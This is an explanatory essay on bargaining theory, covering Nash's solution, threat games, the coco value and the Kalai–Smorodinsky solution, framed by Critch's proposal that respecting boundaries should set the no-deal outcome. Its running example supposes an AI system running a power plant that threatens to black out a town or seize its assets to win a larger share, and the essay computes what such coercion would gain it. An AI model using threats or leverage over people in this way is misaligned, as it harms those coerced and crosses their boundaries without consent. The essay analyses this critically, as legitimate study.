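# Respect for Boundaries as the No-Deal Outcome in Bargaining Between AI Systems and Humans

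## The claim and the terms it uses

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about two parties who could both gain by cooperating but disagree about how to share the gain. Its best-known theories start from what each party gets if the talks fail. That pair of payoffs is the no-deal outcome (textbooks also call it the disagreement point), and changing it generally changes the agreement that a theory recommends. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) proposed defining the no-deal outcome by the boundaries that people, groups and states already have, such as skin, fences and borders. Under this rule, the boundary-based default, which Critch sums up as "go home and do your own thing", each party keeps what lies inside its own boundary and neither crosses the other's.

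Critch also connects the idea to AI, arguing that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold, especially those around human bodies and minds, territory, and computer networks.

### What there is to share

The running example in Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) is a house sale. Aruna would sell a house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000 for it. Both want a sale, but at different prices. The £20,000 between their limits is the surplus, the amount that an agreement adds to what the two would have without one. At a price of £62,000, Aruna gets £12,000 of the surplus and Mohan gets £8,000.

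The surplus shrinks as the parties' outcomes without a deal improve. Muthoo supposes that the housing market might pick up while the two are haggling, in which case Aruna would sell to somebody else at a profit of £3,000 and Mohan would find another house and come out £7,000 ahead. Aruna then has no reason to accept less than £53,000, nor Mohan to pay more than £63,000, so only £10,000 remains to divide. If Aruna's profit after a breakdown were £8,000, the lowest price she would accept would rise to £58,000, and Mohan would face worse terms without having done anything differently.

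Negotiators often call this fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The term covers several things that Muthoo distinguishes. An outside option is something a party can leave the talks to take, such as a fixed offer from another buyer. An inside option is what a party enjoys while the talks continue, as Aruna does by living in the house. If Aruna and Mohan would have settled at £60,000 anyway, a rival offer of £59,000 doesn't help Aruna, because Mohan knows she would lose money by taking it, but an offer of £62,000 would force him to match it. A payoff that arrives when talks collapse for reasons outside anyone's control improves Aruna's position even when it is small. A no-deal payoff, in the strict sense, is what a party gets once the talks have failed for good.

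### Payoffs, and a scale with no zero

The house example is simple because prices can measure its outcomes. Many bargains concern things without a price, so theorists use utilities instead, which are numbers that record how a party ranks outcomes, including gambles over outcomes. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) took this method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book set out the theory of games. Suppose a town scores no deal at 30 and its best possible deal at 100. If another deal scores 72, the town likes it exactly as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best deal and a 40% chance of no deal, because 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72.

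The numbers carry no more information than that. If u is a valid scale for the town, so is au + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. For example, doubling every score and subtracting 60 makes no deal 0, the best deal 140 and the middling deal 84. The town still ranks every outcome and every gamble as before. A 60% chance of the best deal, with no deal otherwise, is worth 0.6 × 140 = 84, which still equals the middling deal. The preferences of a person, a town or an AI system therefore don't determine which outcome is worth zero to it, or fix an exchange rate between points on its scale and points on another party's.

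For an AI system, the numbers describe which outcomes it picks over others. They need not represent anything it feels, since the mathematics requires only that its choices be consistent.

Nash set the missing zero at the outcome where the two parties do not cooperate, which the 1950 paper treats as the natural place for it, and gains are measured from there. This does not determine what happens when the parties do not cooperate, and Critch wants to use boundaries to answer that question.

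### Boundaries, and what it means to cross one

Critch uses "boundary" to mean roughly a generalized membrane, a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. Examples are the skin around a body, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network and its users, and the border around a state. The separation must be more than the private opinion of whoever is inside it, so an arbitrary rule that someone announces does not count.

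Some social norms maintain separations. In a culture with a norm against touching people without asking, an employee who wants to hug the boss has to ask first. Critch also uses "living" fairly loosely, applying it even to a country whose government is in disarray and which hardly acts as a single agent. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that a good deal of academic work, such as Karl Friston's, already treats boundaries as essential to living things. Critch agreed and limited the complaint to fields such as economics and game theory.

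Critch's later essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) defines respecting a boundary as approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. "Ask before you enter my home" is a norm of respect for boundaries, while "Keep up with each season's fashions" is not, however many people follow it. Crossing a boundary without consent therefore means entering, taking or interfering without permission. The boundary need not be physical. For example, a company crosses one when it takes money from another company's bank account without permission.

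Some boundary crossings take only information, and these can directly change a bargain. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* (2023), a LessWrong post, retells an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A seller wants $500 to $800 for a used computer, a buyer would pay $400 to $600, and they might normally settle at $550. A buyer who is good at reading social cues notices that the seller is already happy with the trade and pushes the price lower. The post treats the privacy of the seller's thoughts as a boundary like any other.

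*Acausal normalcy* describes a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, so some effects still get through. Smoke drifts over fences, and one town's pumping lowers another's river. Some convention has to set how much of this counts as a crossing. Critch defined boundaries for living systems, so applying the idea to an AI system extends the definition. It is not obvious where such a system ends, or whether the machines it runs on are inside its boundary or their owner's.

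### A town and a power plant

Suppose that a town has a neighbour, a power plant that an AI system runs. Stipulate that the plant and its control network lie inside the AI system's boundary, and that the town's land, people and wiring lie inside the town's. The two could trade electricity, cooling water, building permits and money on all sorts of terms. Write each outcome as a pair, with the town's payoff x first and the AI system's payoff y second. Agreements can reach any pair that meets these limits:

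x ≤ 100, y ≤ 80, x + y ≤ 120

Without a deal, the town relies on its own generators and the AI system runs the plant for its own purposes. If neither interferes with the other, the payoffs are (30, 20).

The pairs within the limits make up the feasible set. Plotted with the town's payoff on the horizontal axis, it is a rectangle 100 wide and 80 high, with its top right corner cut off by a straight line from (40, 80) to (100, 20). The plot leaves out payoffs below zero, which neither side would agree to. The line is the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements at which neither side can gain unless the other loses.

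| Payoffs (town, AI system) | Where the pair lies |
|---|---|
| (30, 20) | The no-deal outcome |
| (50, 40) | Better than no deal for both, but both could still gain |
| (90, 30) | On the frontier |
| (100, 20) | One end of the frontier; the AI system gains nothing over no deal |
| (40, 80) | The other end; the town gains 10 and the AI system 60 |
| (20, 80) | Feasible, but the town does better with no deal |
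| (90, 60) | Out of reach, since the total is 150 |

The surplus is 120 − 50 = 70 points. The town could in principle take all of it, but the AI system could not, because it reaches its cap of 80 while the town is still 10 points above what it would get with no deal.

The equation x + y = 120 means that, along the frontier, each point the town gives up becomes one point for the AI system, as when the town pays for something in money that both value at a constant rate. Economists call this transferable utility. It doesn't imply that a point does equal good to each side, a comparison that utility scales don't allow. Doubling the town's scale changes the equation to x/2 + y = 120 but leaves exactly the same deals on the line. Nash showed that when both sides value money this way, the agreements that improve on no deal form a right triangle with two equal sides. In the example, those sides start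 at (30, 20) and are 70 points long, except that the AI system's cap cuts off the top 10 points.

The frontier is straight for convenience, but the feasible set has no dents because two parties who can agree on either of two deals can also agree to choose between them by coin toss. A fair toss between (100, 20) and (40, 80) has an expected value of (70, 50), the midpoint of the line between them. Nash used this argument to justify assuming that the feasible set is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

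Nothing so far singles out one point on the frontier. Nash and later theorists proposed solutions that do, taking the no-deal outcome as given. Even without those solutions, the no-deal outcome affects which agreements are acceptable. If the town's no-deal payoff were 60 instead of 30, the town would reject any agreement worth less than 60 to it, which would rule out a third of the frontier.

### Three things that "default" can mean

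The pair (30, 20) depends on the condition "if each keeps to itself". Calling that condition the natural default could be a prediction about what will happen if the talks fail, a description of what both sides take for granted by convention, or a moral claim that gains and losses should be counted from there. One of these can easily be true when another is false.

Philosophers met this problem in distinguishing threats from offers. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline and an offer does not, so the distinction depends on the baseline. In 1969, Robert Nozick defined the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that each of these words has both a predictive and a moral use, and the two uses give different answers in Nozick's own example. A slave owner who regularly beats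 a slave proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can expect, which is a beating, but a threat if the baseline is how people should be treated, since nobody should be beaten for no reason.

The same trick works in the plant example. Suppose the AI system has cut the town's power lines after every failed negotiation for ten years. The town now expects this, so by the predictive standard, a promise to leave the lines alone this time is a concession that merits something in return. By the moral standard, the AI system is asking the town to trade for something it already had a right to.

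When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. That goes too far, because people would prefer free electricity, so cutting off a customer who refuses to pay would count as coercion. Alan Wertheimer, whose book set the standard for later work, asked whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often depends on their rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

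Convention is a separate matter. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow without fixing a time or place, and the phone network is down. Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, expects most readers to pick the Eiffel Tower at noon. The economist Thomas Schelling's term for this is a focal point, which each person chooses because each expects the other to see it as the obvious choice. This works much less well if only one person has lost a phone and the other may not know it, because then they do not both know that they are guessing. A fence or a border could be a focal point when talks fail. But Critch explicitly distinguishes what a population would converge on from what is good.

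The LessWrong post on coordination norms gives a reason why such a convention might spread. Poker players who find that a table tolerates sly tricks can leave for one that does not, and the post compares this to repeated games in which cooperative groups outcompete the rest. This is an argument by analogy, without data, and leaving helps only those who can do it, unlike a town that cannot move away from its power plant.

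The meanings are easy to confuse, partly because they influence each other. *Acausal normalcy* describes how what is common becomes a focal point for what people approve of, and vice versa. But each meaning needs different evidence. Records of how earlier talks ended bear on the prediction, while asking each side what it thinks the other takes for granted would test the convention. Neither would show that (30, 20) is a fair starting point. It might not be fair if the town had drawn its boundary around a river that it took from someone else.

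Critch uses all three kinds of consideration, asking first whether a physical barrier already protects each side, then, if not, whether a social convention does, and if neither does, whether both sides would have agreed to a convention before knowing their own positions. Nash (1950) did not need to choose among them, because in that paper's simple case nothing one party does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being, even after talks fail. That case does not cover an AI system that controls the town's power lines.

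## 1950 to 1953: Nash's solution, without threats and with them

Nash wanted to work out what the chance to bargain should be worth to each of two people. His 1950 paper covers only parties who cannot affect each other without consent. That restriction amounts to a strict version of the boundary-based default, since it excludes even smoke drifting over a fence. But Nash was limiting the theory to situations in which nobody can cross a boundary, while Critch proposes a rule for parties who could cross one and don't. In 1953 Nash removed the restriction, which can leave the town in the plant example 12.5 points worse off.

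### From four assumptions to a product

Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, know each other's preferences in full and are equally good at bargaining. Equal skill is a doubtful assumption for a town that faces an AI system. It does mean that any advantage in the theory has to come from the payoffs, and none of it from clever haggling. Nash then laid down conditions that the agreement should meet. The economist Joel Watson (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *Nash, John Forbes (1928–2015)*, counts four:

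1. Efficiency: the two don't settle on an outcome if another feasible one is better for both.
2. Symmetry: if the two positions are interchangeable, so that swapping the payoffs in any feasible pair gives another feasible pair, both sides gain the same amount.
3. Indifference to the units of utility: stretching either side's scale doesn't change which deal they reach.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the two would pick a certain deal from a large set, they would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it.

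The fourth condition is the least obvious. Nash defended it by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain deal anyway should be willing to agree beforehand to ignore some of the other possible deals.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the feasible agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the no-deal outcome. In the plant example, that product is (x − 30)(y − 20). The two gains add up to 70 anywhere on the frontier, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gains 35, and the agreement is (65, 55), with a product of 1,225. The product is 1,200 at (70, 50) and 600 at (90, 30).

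The proof is short enough to follow with these numbers. Dividing every gain by 35, which the third condition allows, puts no deal at (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product at (1, 1). No feasible pair of rescaled gains then adds up to more than 2. This is clear from the town's straight frontier, and it also holds for curved ones. If some feasible pair did add up to more than 2, the line from (1, 1) to that pair would also be feasible, because the feasible set is convex. A small step along the line would change the gains to 1 + p and 1 + q, with p + q above zero, and their product would be 1 + p + q + pq. For a small enough step, pq is negligible next to p + q, so the product would exceed 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum.

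The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side along the line where the gains add to 2. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency would put the agreement somewhere on that side, and symmetry would put it at (1, 1). The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition the agreement stays there. Converting back to the original units gives (65, 55).

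In the plant example, the fourth condition means that the AI system's cap does not affect the Nash solution. The cap makes the real feasible set lopsided, but the solution would be (65, 55) whether the cap were 80, 60 or absent. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected this feature in 1975 and proposed a rival solution.

At the Nash solution, a small move along the frontier raises one side's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. At (65, 55), one point is a thirty-fifth of either side's gain. At (90, 30), one point is a tenth of the AI system's gain but only a sixtieth of the town's, so moving points to the AI system raises the product of the gains. Percentages of a gain don't depend on either side's units, so the rule works even when nobody can compare the two sides' scales.

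### Bill and Jack trade without money

In Nash's own example, two people can swap goods but have no money. Each good has a value to each person, and a set of goods is worth the sum of the values of the goods in it.

| Item | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
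| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

The no-deal outcome is that each keeps his own goods, which are worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack. In the Nash solution, Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9, a gain of 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

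Nash's solution gives Jack the ball, although Bill values it at 2 and Jack at only 1. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and their product 56. Giving it to Jack reduces Bill's gain by a seventh but raises Jack's by a quarter, so the product rises to 60. Bill's 2 points and Jack's 1 are on scales that can't be compared, so the transfer doesn't waste a point.

The example assumes that neither boy can take the other's goods. Suppose instead that Bill could walk off with the pen if the talks failed. With no deal, Bill would then have goods worth 22 to him and Jack would have goods worth 5 to him. Among plain swaps, the largest product of gains is now 20, and it comes from the same trade except that Bill keeps the ball. Bill still gets the pen, but he gives up less for it because he could have taken it without asking.

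When a bargain involves money and both sides value it at a constant rate, Nash's solution gives them equal profits. Aruna and Mohan, whose limits were £50,000 and £70,000, would settle at £60,000.

### The 1953 game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats matter. The work was not an afterthought, since the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had published a version of it under the same title in 1950. Nash now started from what each side could do to the other, and described the negotiation as a game with fixed steps:

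1. Each side chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no agreement, and binds itself to it. The two choose at the same time.
2. Each side then demands a payoff, again at the same time.
3. If the two demands are feasible together, each side gets what it demanded. If not, both sides carry out their threats.

Nash uses "threat" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. A town that commits to running its own generators if bargaining fails has made a threat, even though this harms nobody.

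Solving the game starts with the demands. Suppose the threats lead to (30, 20) and the town demands 90. The AI system's best reply is to demand 30, because 31 would cause a breakdown and leave it with 20, while 29 would give up a point. The town's best reply to 30 is 90 for the same reason. Neither can gain by changing its demand alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. But so is every other point on the frontier, so the game alone predicts almost nothing.

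Nash singled out one equilibrium, as Watson recounts, by supposing that both sides are slightly unsure where the edge of the feasible set lies, so demands near it succeed only with some probability. Asking for one more point then adds about the same risk of breakdown whichever side does it. At (90, 30) an extra point would raise the town's gain by a tenth and the AI system's by a sixtieth, so the town has much more reason to ask for more. The demands are in equilibrium only where a point is worth the same fraction of each side's gain. As the uncertainty disappears, the equilibrium demands approach (65, 55), which is again the Nash solution.

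Nash also derived the threat game's result from axioms. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) quotes him on the two methods: "Each helps to justify and clarify the other." Economists still use the name "Nash program" for the search for games that lead to solutions first derived from axioms.

### What a threat is worth

Both sides can foresee the result of the demands, so each chooses the threat that will lead to the best agreement for itself. All the agreements lie on the frontier, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Choosing threats is therefore purely competitive, even though the bargaining as a whole is not, and Nash proved that each side has only one equilibrium payoff.

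When the sides can pay each other, the answer is a simple formula. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit it to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Let s be the largest total that the two can reach together. If the threats would give them a and b, each gets its no-deal payoff plus half the surplus, so the first side receives

a + (s − a − b)/2 = s/2 + (a − b)/2

and the second receives s/2 − (a − b)/2. The threats matter only through the difference a − b, which the first side wants to make as large as possible and the second as small as possible. That is a zero-sum game, and its value is called d. The first side gets half of s plus half of d, and the second gets half of s minus half of d.

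In the plant example s is 120. If neither side interferes with the other, the difference is 30 − 20 = 10 and the agreement is (65, 55), as before. Suppose the AI system can cut the town's power, which would take away all 30 of the town's points and 5 of the AI system's. The no-deal outcome becomes (0, 15), the difference becomes −15, and the agreement moves to (52.5, 67.5). The AI system gains 12.5 points from the threat, and in the theory it never has to carry the threat out.

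The side making the threat gains half the difference between the harm to the other side and the harm to itself, here (30 − 5)/2. A threat can therefore benefit a side even if carrying it out would hurt that side badly. If cutting the power took 20 points from the AI system and left it with nothing, the threat would still gain it 5 points.

The town may have threats of its own. Suppose it can shut off the plant's cooling water, which would lower the AI system's payoff by 12 points and the town's by 2.

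| If talks fail | No-deal outcome | Difference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side interferes | (30, 20) | 10 | (65, 55) |
| The AI system cuts the power | (0, 15) | −15 | (52.5, 67.5) |
| The town shuts off the water | (28, 8) | 20 | (70, 50) |
| Both | (−2, 3) | −5 | (57.5, 62.5) |

Whatever the other side does, the AI system gets a better agreement by threatening to cut the power, and the town gets a better one by threatening to shut off the water. The theory therefore predicts both threats. The town wins back 5 of the points that it lost, but a breakdown would now leave the town 32 points and the AI system 17 points worse off than if both had kept to themselves. This doesn't matter for Nash's perfectly informed bargainers, whose talks never fail. Real negotiators can misjudge each other, and if their talks fail as a result, they end up at (−2, 3).

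Threat power isn't always easy to spot. Kohlberg and Neyman give a game in which player 1 has two options and player 2 has two replies. The first option leads to (2, 1) or (−1, −2), depending on the reply, and the second leads to (−2, −1) or (1, 2). Nash's solution is (2, 1), because the first option leaves player 1 exactly one point ahead whatever player 2 does. This advantage is easy to miss because the feasible payoffs are symmetrical and each player can guarantee an average payoff of 0 on their own, which suggests splitting the best total of 3 evenly, at 1.5 each.

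### Why anyone would believe the threat

Once talks have failed, the AI system would lose 5 points and gain nothing by cutting the power. If it cares only about its payoffs, it will leave the power on, and a town that knows this can ignore the threat. Nash recognized this problem and avoided it by assuming that threats are binding. As Serrano quotes him, the theory needs "a sort of umpire" to enforce threats as well as bargains. Courts do something like this for bargains, but it is hard to imagine a court ordering an AI system to carry out its threat to black out a town.

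Nash's result can hold even when threats are optional. Mao (1993) studied three versions of the game in which players choose whether to commit themselves to a threat. With two players, all three versions gave essentially Nash's result, but with more than two, the result depended on the version. Players in all three could still commit themselves if they wanted to.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, replaced the umpire who enforces threats with a concern for reputation. In their model, two parties act in every period, receive payoffs while they bargain, and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Each party has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it follows a fixed plan such as always demanding the same amount. A rational party can imitate a stubborn one, and the other side can't be sure which it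 is facing. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, each party can secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat game. To do this, it demands that payoff, accepts nothing less, and carries out its Nash threat in every period until the other side gives in.

This version is harsher for the town than the original, because the AI system would cut the power on the first day and leave it off until the town accepted 52.5, rather than announce that it will cut the power if talks fail. The threat then determines what the town receives during the talks, which Muthoo calls its inside option. The model still requires somebody to enforce the final contract, but reputation is enough to make the threats believable.

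In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) returned to the two-stage game and formalized a suggestion about choosing among its equilibria that Nash had made but not pursued. They then applied similar reasoning to a game with no final period, in which enforcing threats is much less of a problem. Together the two papers make the threat solution look less like an artefact of Nash's rules, but they don't make it fair.

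*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) is mainly about cooperation between distant agents who can't communicate but treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose. It also raises both complaints about Nash's threats in ordinary bargaining, noting that they require an ability to commit to acts against one's own interest, which people often lack, and that they may produce agreements by coercion. It concludes that a party should not measure its gains from trade against an outcome the other side has threatened to bring about. An AI system might weaken the first complaint, for instance if it ran on code that the town could inspect and the AI could not change. The complaint about coercion would remain and, if anything, become more pressing. Later theorists have looked for bargaining rules that resist threats.

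### The coco value

Others besides Nash worked on bargaining with threats in the 1950s, and for a time the field seemed to have several competing answers. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, pointed out that these answers are all the same when the two players can pay each other in money. They call the shared answer the coco value, short for "cooperative–competitive".

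Their example is two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Every day, each vendor must choose between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| Daily profit in dollars (vendor 1, vendor 2) | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
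| Vendor 1 at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

Left to themselves, both go to the beach and make $400 between them. The best total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, but vendor 2 won't go there for $80.

The method splits every cell into a shared part, the average of the two profits, and a competitive part, half the difference between them. The largest shared part is 340 each. The competitive part is a zero-sum game in which both vendors choose the beach, and its value to vendor 1 is 100. Adding the two gives (440, 240). Vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 a day to stay at the airport. Each makes $140 more than under open competition.

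The solutions coincide because, when money can change hands freely, the frontier is a straight line with no corners missing. Every major theory then raises both players by the same amount from what the threats would have given them. The longer *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, lists Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten among the theorists whose solutions agree, and extends the value to players with private information. Kalai and Kalai note that the result requires binding agreements, side payments and players who don't mind risk. The plant example only partly meets the side-payment requirement because the AI system's cap removes a corner, so theories that agree about the vendors can disagree about the town.

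The vendors threaten ordinary competition. Vendor 1 does not own the beach customers, and vendor 2 crosses nobody's boundary by selling to them. Yet the formula for the vendors is the same one that gave the AI system 12.5 points for being able to black out a town. The formula uses only payoffs, so it does not distinguish between taking a rival's customers and taking a neighbour's electricity. Under the boundary-based default, that distinction determines which no-deal outcome counts.

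One of the Kalais' axioms states that giving a player an additional strategy can never reduce what that player receives. They argue that an arbiter should reward players, or at least not punish them, for revealing more options, because more options can raise the total. That is a good reason when the option is a new kind of trade. But the ability to cut the power adds nothing to the 120 points that the town and the AI system can reach together, and acquiring it still raises the AI system's share from 55 to 67.5. A party that expects to bargain this way has a reason to invest in ways of doing harm. It has no such reason under the boundary-based default, because the no-deal outcome stays at (30, 20) whatever harm it could do. However, an AI system that can cut the power, and can make the town believe that it will, may turn down the 55 points it would get under that default.

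Kohlberg and Neyman treat the value mainly as a measure of what a position is worth to someone willing to exploit it, such as an official who holds up building permits for bribes. They extended it to any number of players by considering the threats that every possible group could make against everyone else. If the output of a large number of people depends on one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth about 25% of that output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5%.

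Punishment lowers these figures quickly. If the regulator faced an expected penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output for blocking the work without good reason, the position's value would be multiplied by (1 − c)². With c at one half, the 25% would fall to about 6%. A penalty would also work in the town's case. If the AI system lost 25 points for cutting the power, in addition to the 5 it already loses, it would lose as much as the town did. The difference between their no-deal payoffs would return to 10, and the agreement would return to (65, 55). The two sides would not have to agree that boundaries are the right baseline, but somebody would have to be able to impose the penalty on the AI system after the talks had failed.

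## From 1975: how far the agreement moves when the no-deal outcome moves

Fixing the no-deal outcome matters more if the agreement depends heavily on it. Nash's solution is quite sensitive to it in the plant example, where the AI system gains 12.5 points just by being able to cut the power. Part of that sensitivity comes from Nash's axioms, and the rival solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 is often less sensitive. Later work found that some fallbacks do not affect the agreement at all.

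### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Under Nash's fourth condition, the AI system's cap of 80 has no effect on the agreement at (65, 55). Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that what a party could hope for should affect what it gets. They therefore used each side's ideal payoff, the most it could get while the other side still receives its no-deal payoff. The two ideal payoffs form the ideal point, which is usually not feasible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is where the straight line from the no-deal outcome to the ideal point crosses the Pareto frontier. There, each side gets the same fraction of its gain at the ideal point.

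For the town and the AI system, with a no-deal outcome of (30, 20), the steps are:

1. The town's ideal payoff is 100, because the AI system still has its 20 points at (100, 20). The AI system's ideal payoff is its cap of 80, which leaves the town up to 40.
2. The greatest possible gains are therefore 100 − 30 = 70 for the town and 80 − 20 = 60 for the AI system.
3. The two cannot both have these gains, which add up to 130, because the surplus is only 70. Each gets 70/130 of its greatest gain, or about 54%.
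4. The town gains 37.7 and the AI system 32.3, so the agreement is (67.7, 52.3).

Because of the cap, the AI system gets 2.7 points less than it would under Nash's solution. If the cap were 60, the agreement would be (74.5, 45.5), and if it were 90, both solutions would give (65, 55).

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three conditions and replaced the fourth with monotonicity. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states it as follows: if the feasible set expands and the other side's ideal payoff stays the same, a party should not end up with less. Nash's solution violates this condition. Suppose a town and an AI system each get 0 without a deal, and can agree on payoffs, with the town's listed first, of (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) or any lottery over these. Nash's solution is (75, 75). Now a new deal, (70, 100), becomes available.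 For any payoff to the AI system, the town can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But the product of the gains is 7,000 at the new deal and 5,625 at the old one, so Nash's solution moves to (70, 100) and the town loses 5 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (76.9, 76.9), which is better for both.

The proof that only this solution meets the four conditions resembles Nash's proof, except that it puts a small symmetric set inside the real one instead of a large one around it. If the payoffs are rescaled so that no deal is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement in the plant example is (7/13, 7/13). The small set contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), this agreement and the lotteries over them. It is symmetric, so by efficiency and symmetry its solution must be (7/13, 7/13). The real feasible set contains the small one and has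 the same ideal point, so by monotonicity each side must get at least 7/13 in it. Neither can get more, because the agreement is on the frontier.

The rule's weakness is that it rewards a party for possible deals that nobody expects to make. If the AI system found an extravagant deal worth 90 to itself, it would gain 2.7 points even if nobody agreed to that deal. It would also have a reason to exaggerate its ideal payoff. Nash's solution gives it no such reason as long as the extravagant deals would not be chosen.

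### Half a point for every point

When the frontier is straight and trades points one for one, Nash's solution splits the total equally and then shifts half the difference between the no-deal payoffs to the side with the higher one, as in the threat game. So the town loses half a point to the AI system whenever the town's no-deal payoff falls by one point or the AI system's rises by one.

The town's agreement therefore falls by half a point for each point destroyed and by a full point for each point taken, because taking a point also improves the AI system's fallback. If the AI system could take all 30 of the town's points after a failed negotiation, the no-deal outcome would be (0, 50). The rule then predicts (35, 85), but the AI system's payoff is capped at 80, so the agreement is (40, 80).

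The table compares the two solutions for this case and for the threats that the town and the AI system can make.

| If talks fail | No-deal outcome | Ideal point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side interferes | (30, 20) | (100, 80) | (65, 55) | (67.7, 52.3) |
| The AI system cuts the power | (0, 15) | (100, 80) | (52.5, 67.5) | (63.6, 56.4) |
| The AI system takes what the town has | (0, 50) | (70, 80) | (40, 80) | (49, 71) |
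| The town shuts off the water | (28, 8) | (100, 80) | (70, 50) | (70, 50) |
| Both the power and the water go off | (−2, 3) | (100, 80) | (57.5, 62.5) | (65.8, 54.2) |

By cutting the power, the AI system gains 12.5 points under Nash's solution but only 4.1 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The blackout raises the town's greatest possible gain from 70 to 100, and the AI system's only from 60 to 65. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives both sides the same fraction of their greatest possible gains, so most of the enlarged surplus goes to the town, which makes up for much of what it lost.

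This protection comes from the caps on the two payoffs, not from any rule against threats. Without the caps, the two solutions would be the same, as they are for the hot-dog vendors, and the power cut would again be worth 12.5 points. Even with the caps, both sides do better by making their threats.

The protection is also weaker against theft. When the AI system takes the town's 30 points, its fallback rises to 50, so the town can get at most 70. The town's agreed share falls by 18.7 points under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, compared with 25 under Nash's. The gap between the solutions would narrow further if the AI system's fallback were 60. Nash's solution would stay at (40, 80) because the cap already binds, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement would move to (45, 75).

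William Thomson's *Monotonicity of Bargaining Solutions with Respect to the Disagreement Point* (1987) studies how the agreement changes when only the no-deal outcome changes. When two parties bargain, raising one party's no-deal payoff never hurts that party under either Nash's solution or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Under Nash's, a better fallback shrinks the party's gain from the old agreement, so one more point becomes a larger percentage of that gain and the agreement shifts in its favour. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the old agreement now gives the party a smaller fraction of its greatest possible gain, while the other side's fraction is the same or larger, so the agreement has to move in the first party's favour. Because any move along the frontier that helps one side hurts the other, both solutions can reward a party for improving its own fallback or for damaging the other side's.

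As Kıbrıs notes, a utilitarian rule, which picks the deal with the largest total payoff, ignores the no-deal outcome, so it can recommend a deal one side would refuse. It also depends on comparing the two sides' scales, and in the plant example it could not choose among the deals on the frontier, since they all total 120.

The no-deal outcome also has more influence over a party that fears it. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the tariff the country may keep on European goods, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both sides are indifferent to risk, both solutions set the tariff at 0.5. If the candidate dislikes risk, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 0.33 under Nash's solution and 0.38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The candidate gets a worse deal because it would rather accept one than gamble on something better. Each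 side would therefore like to appear less worried about risk than it is.

### Delay or breakdown

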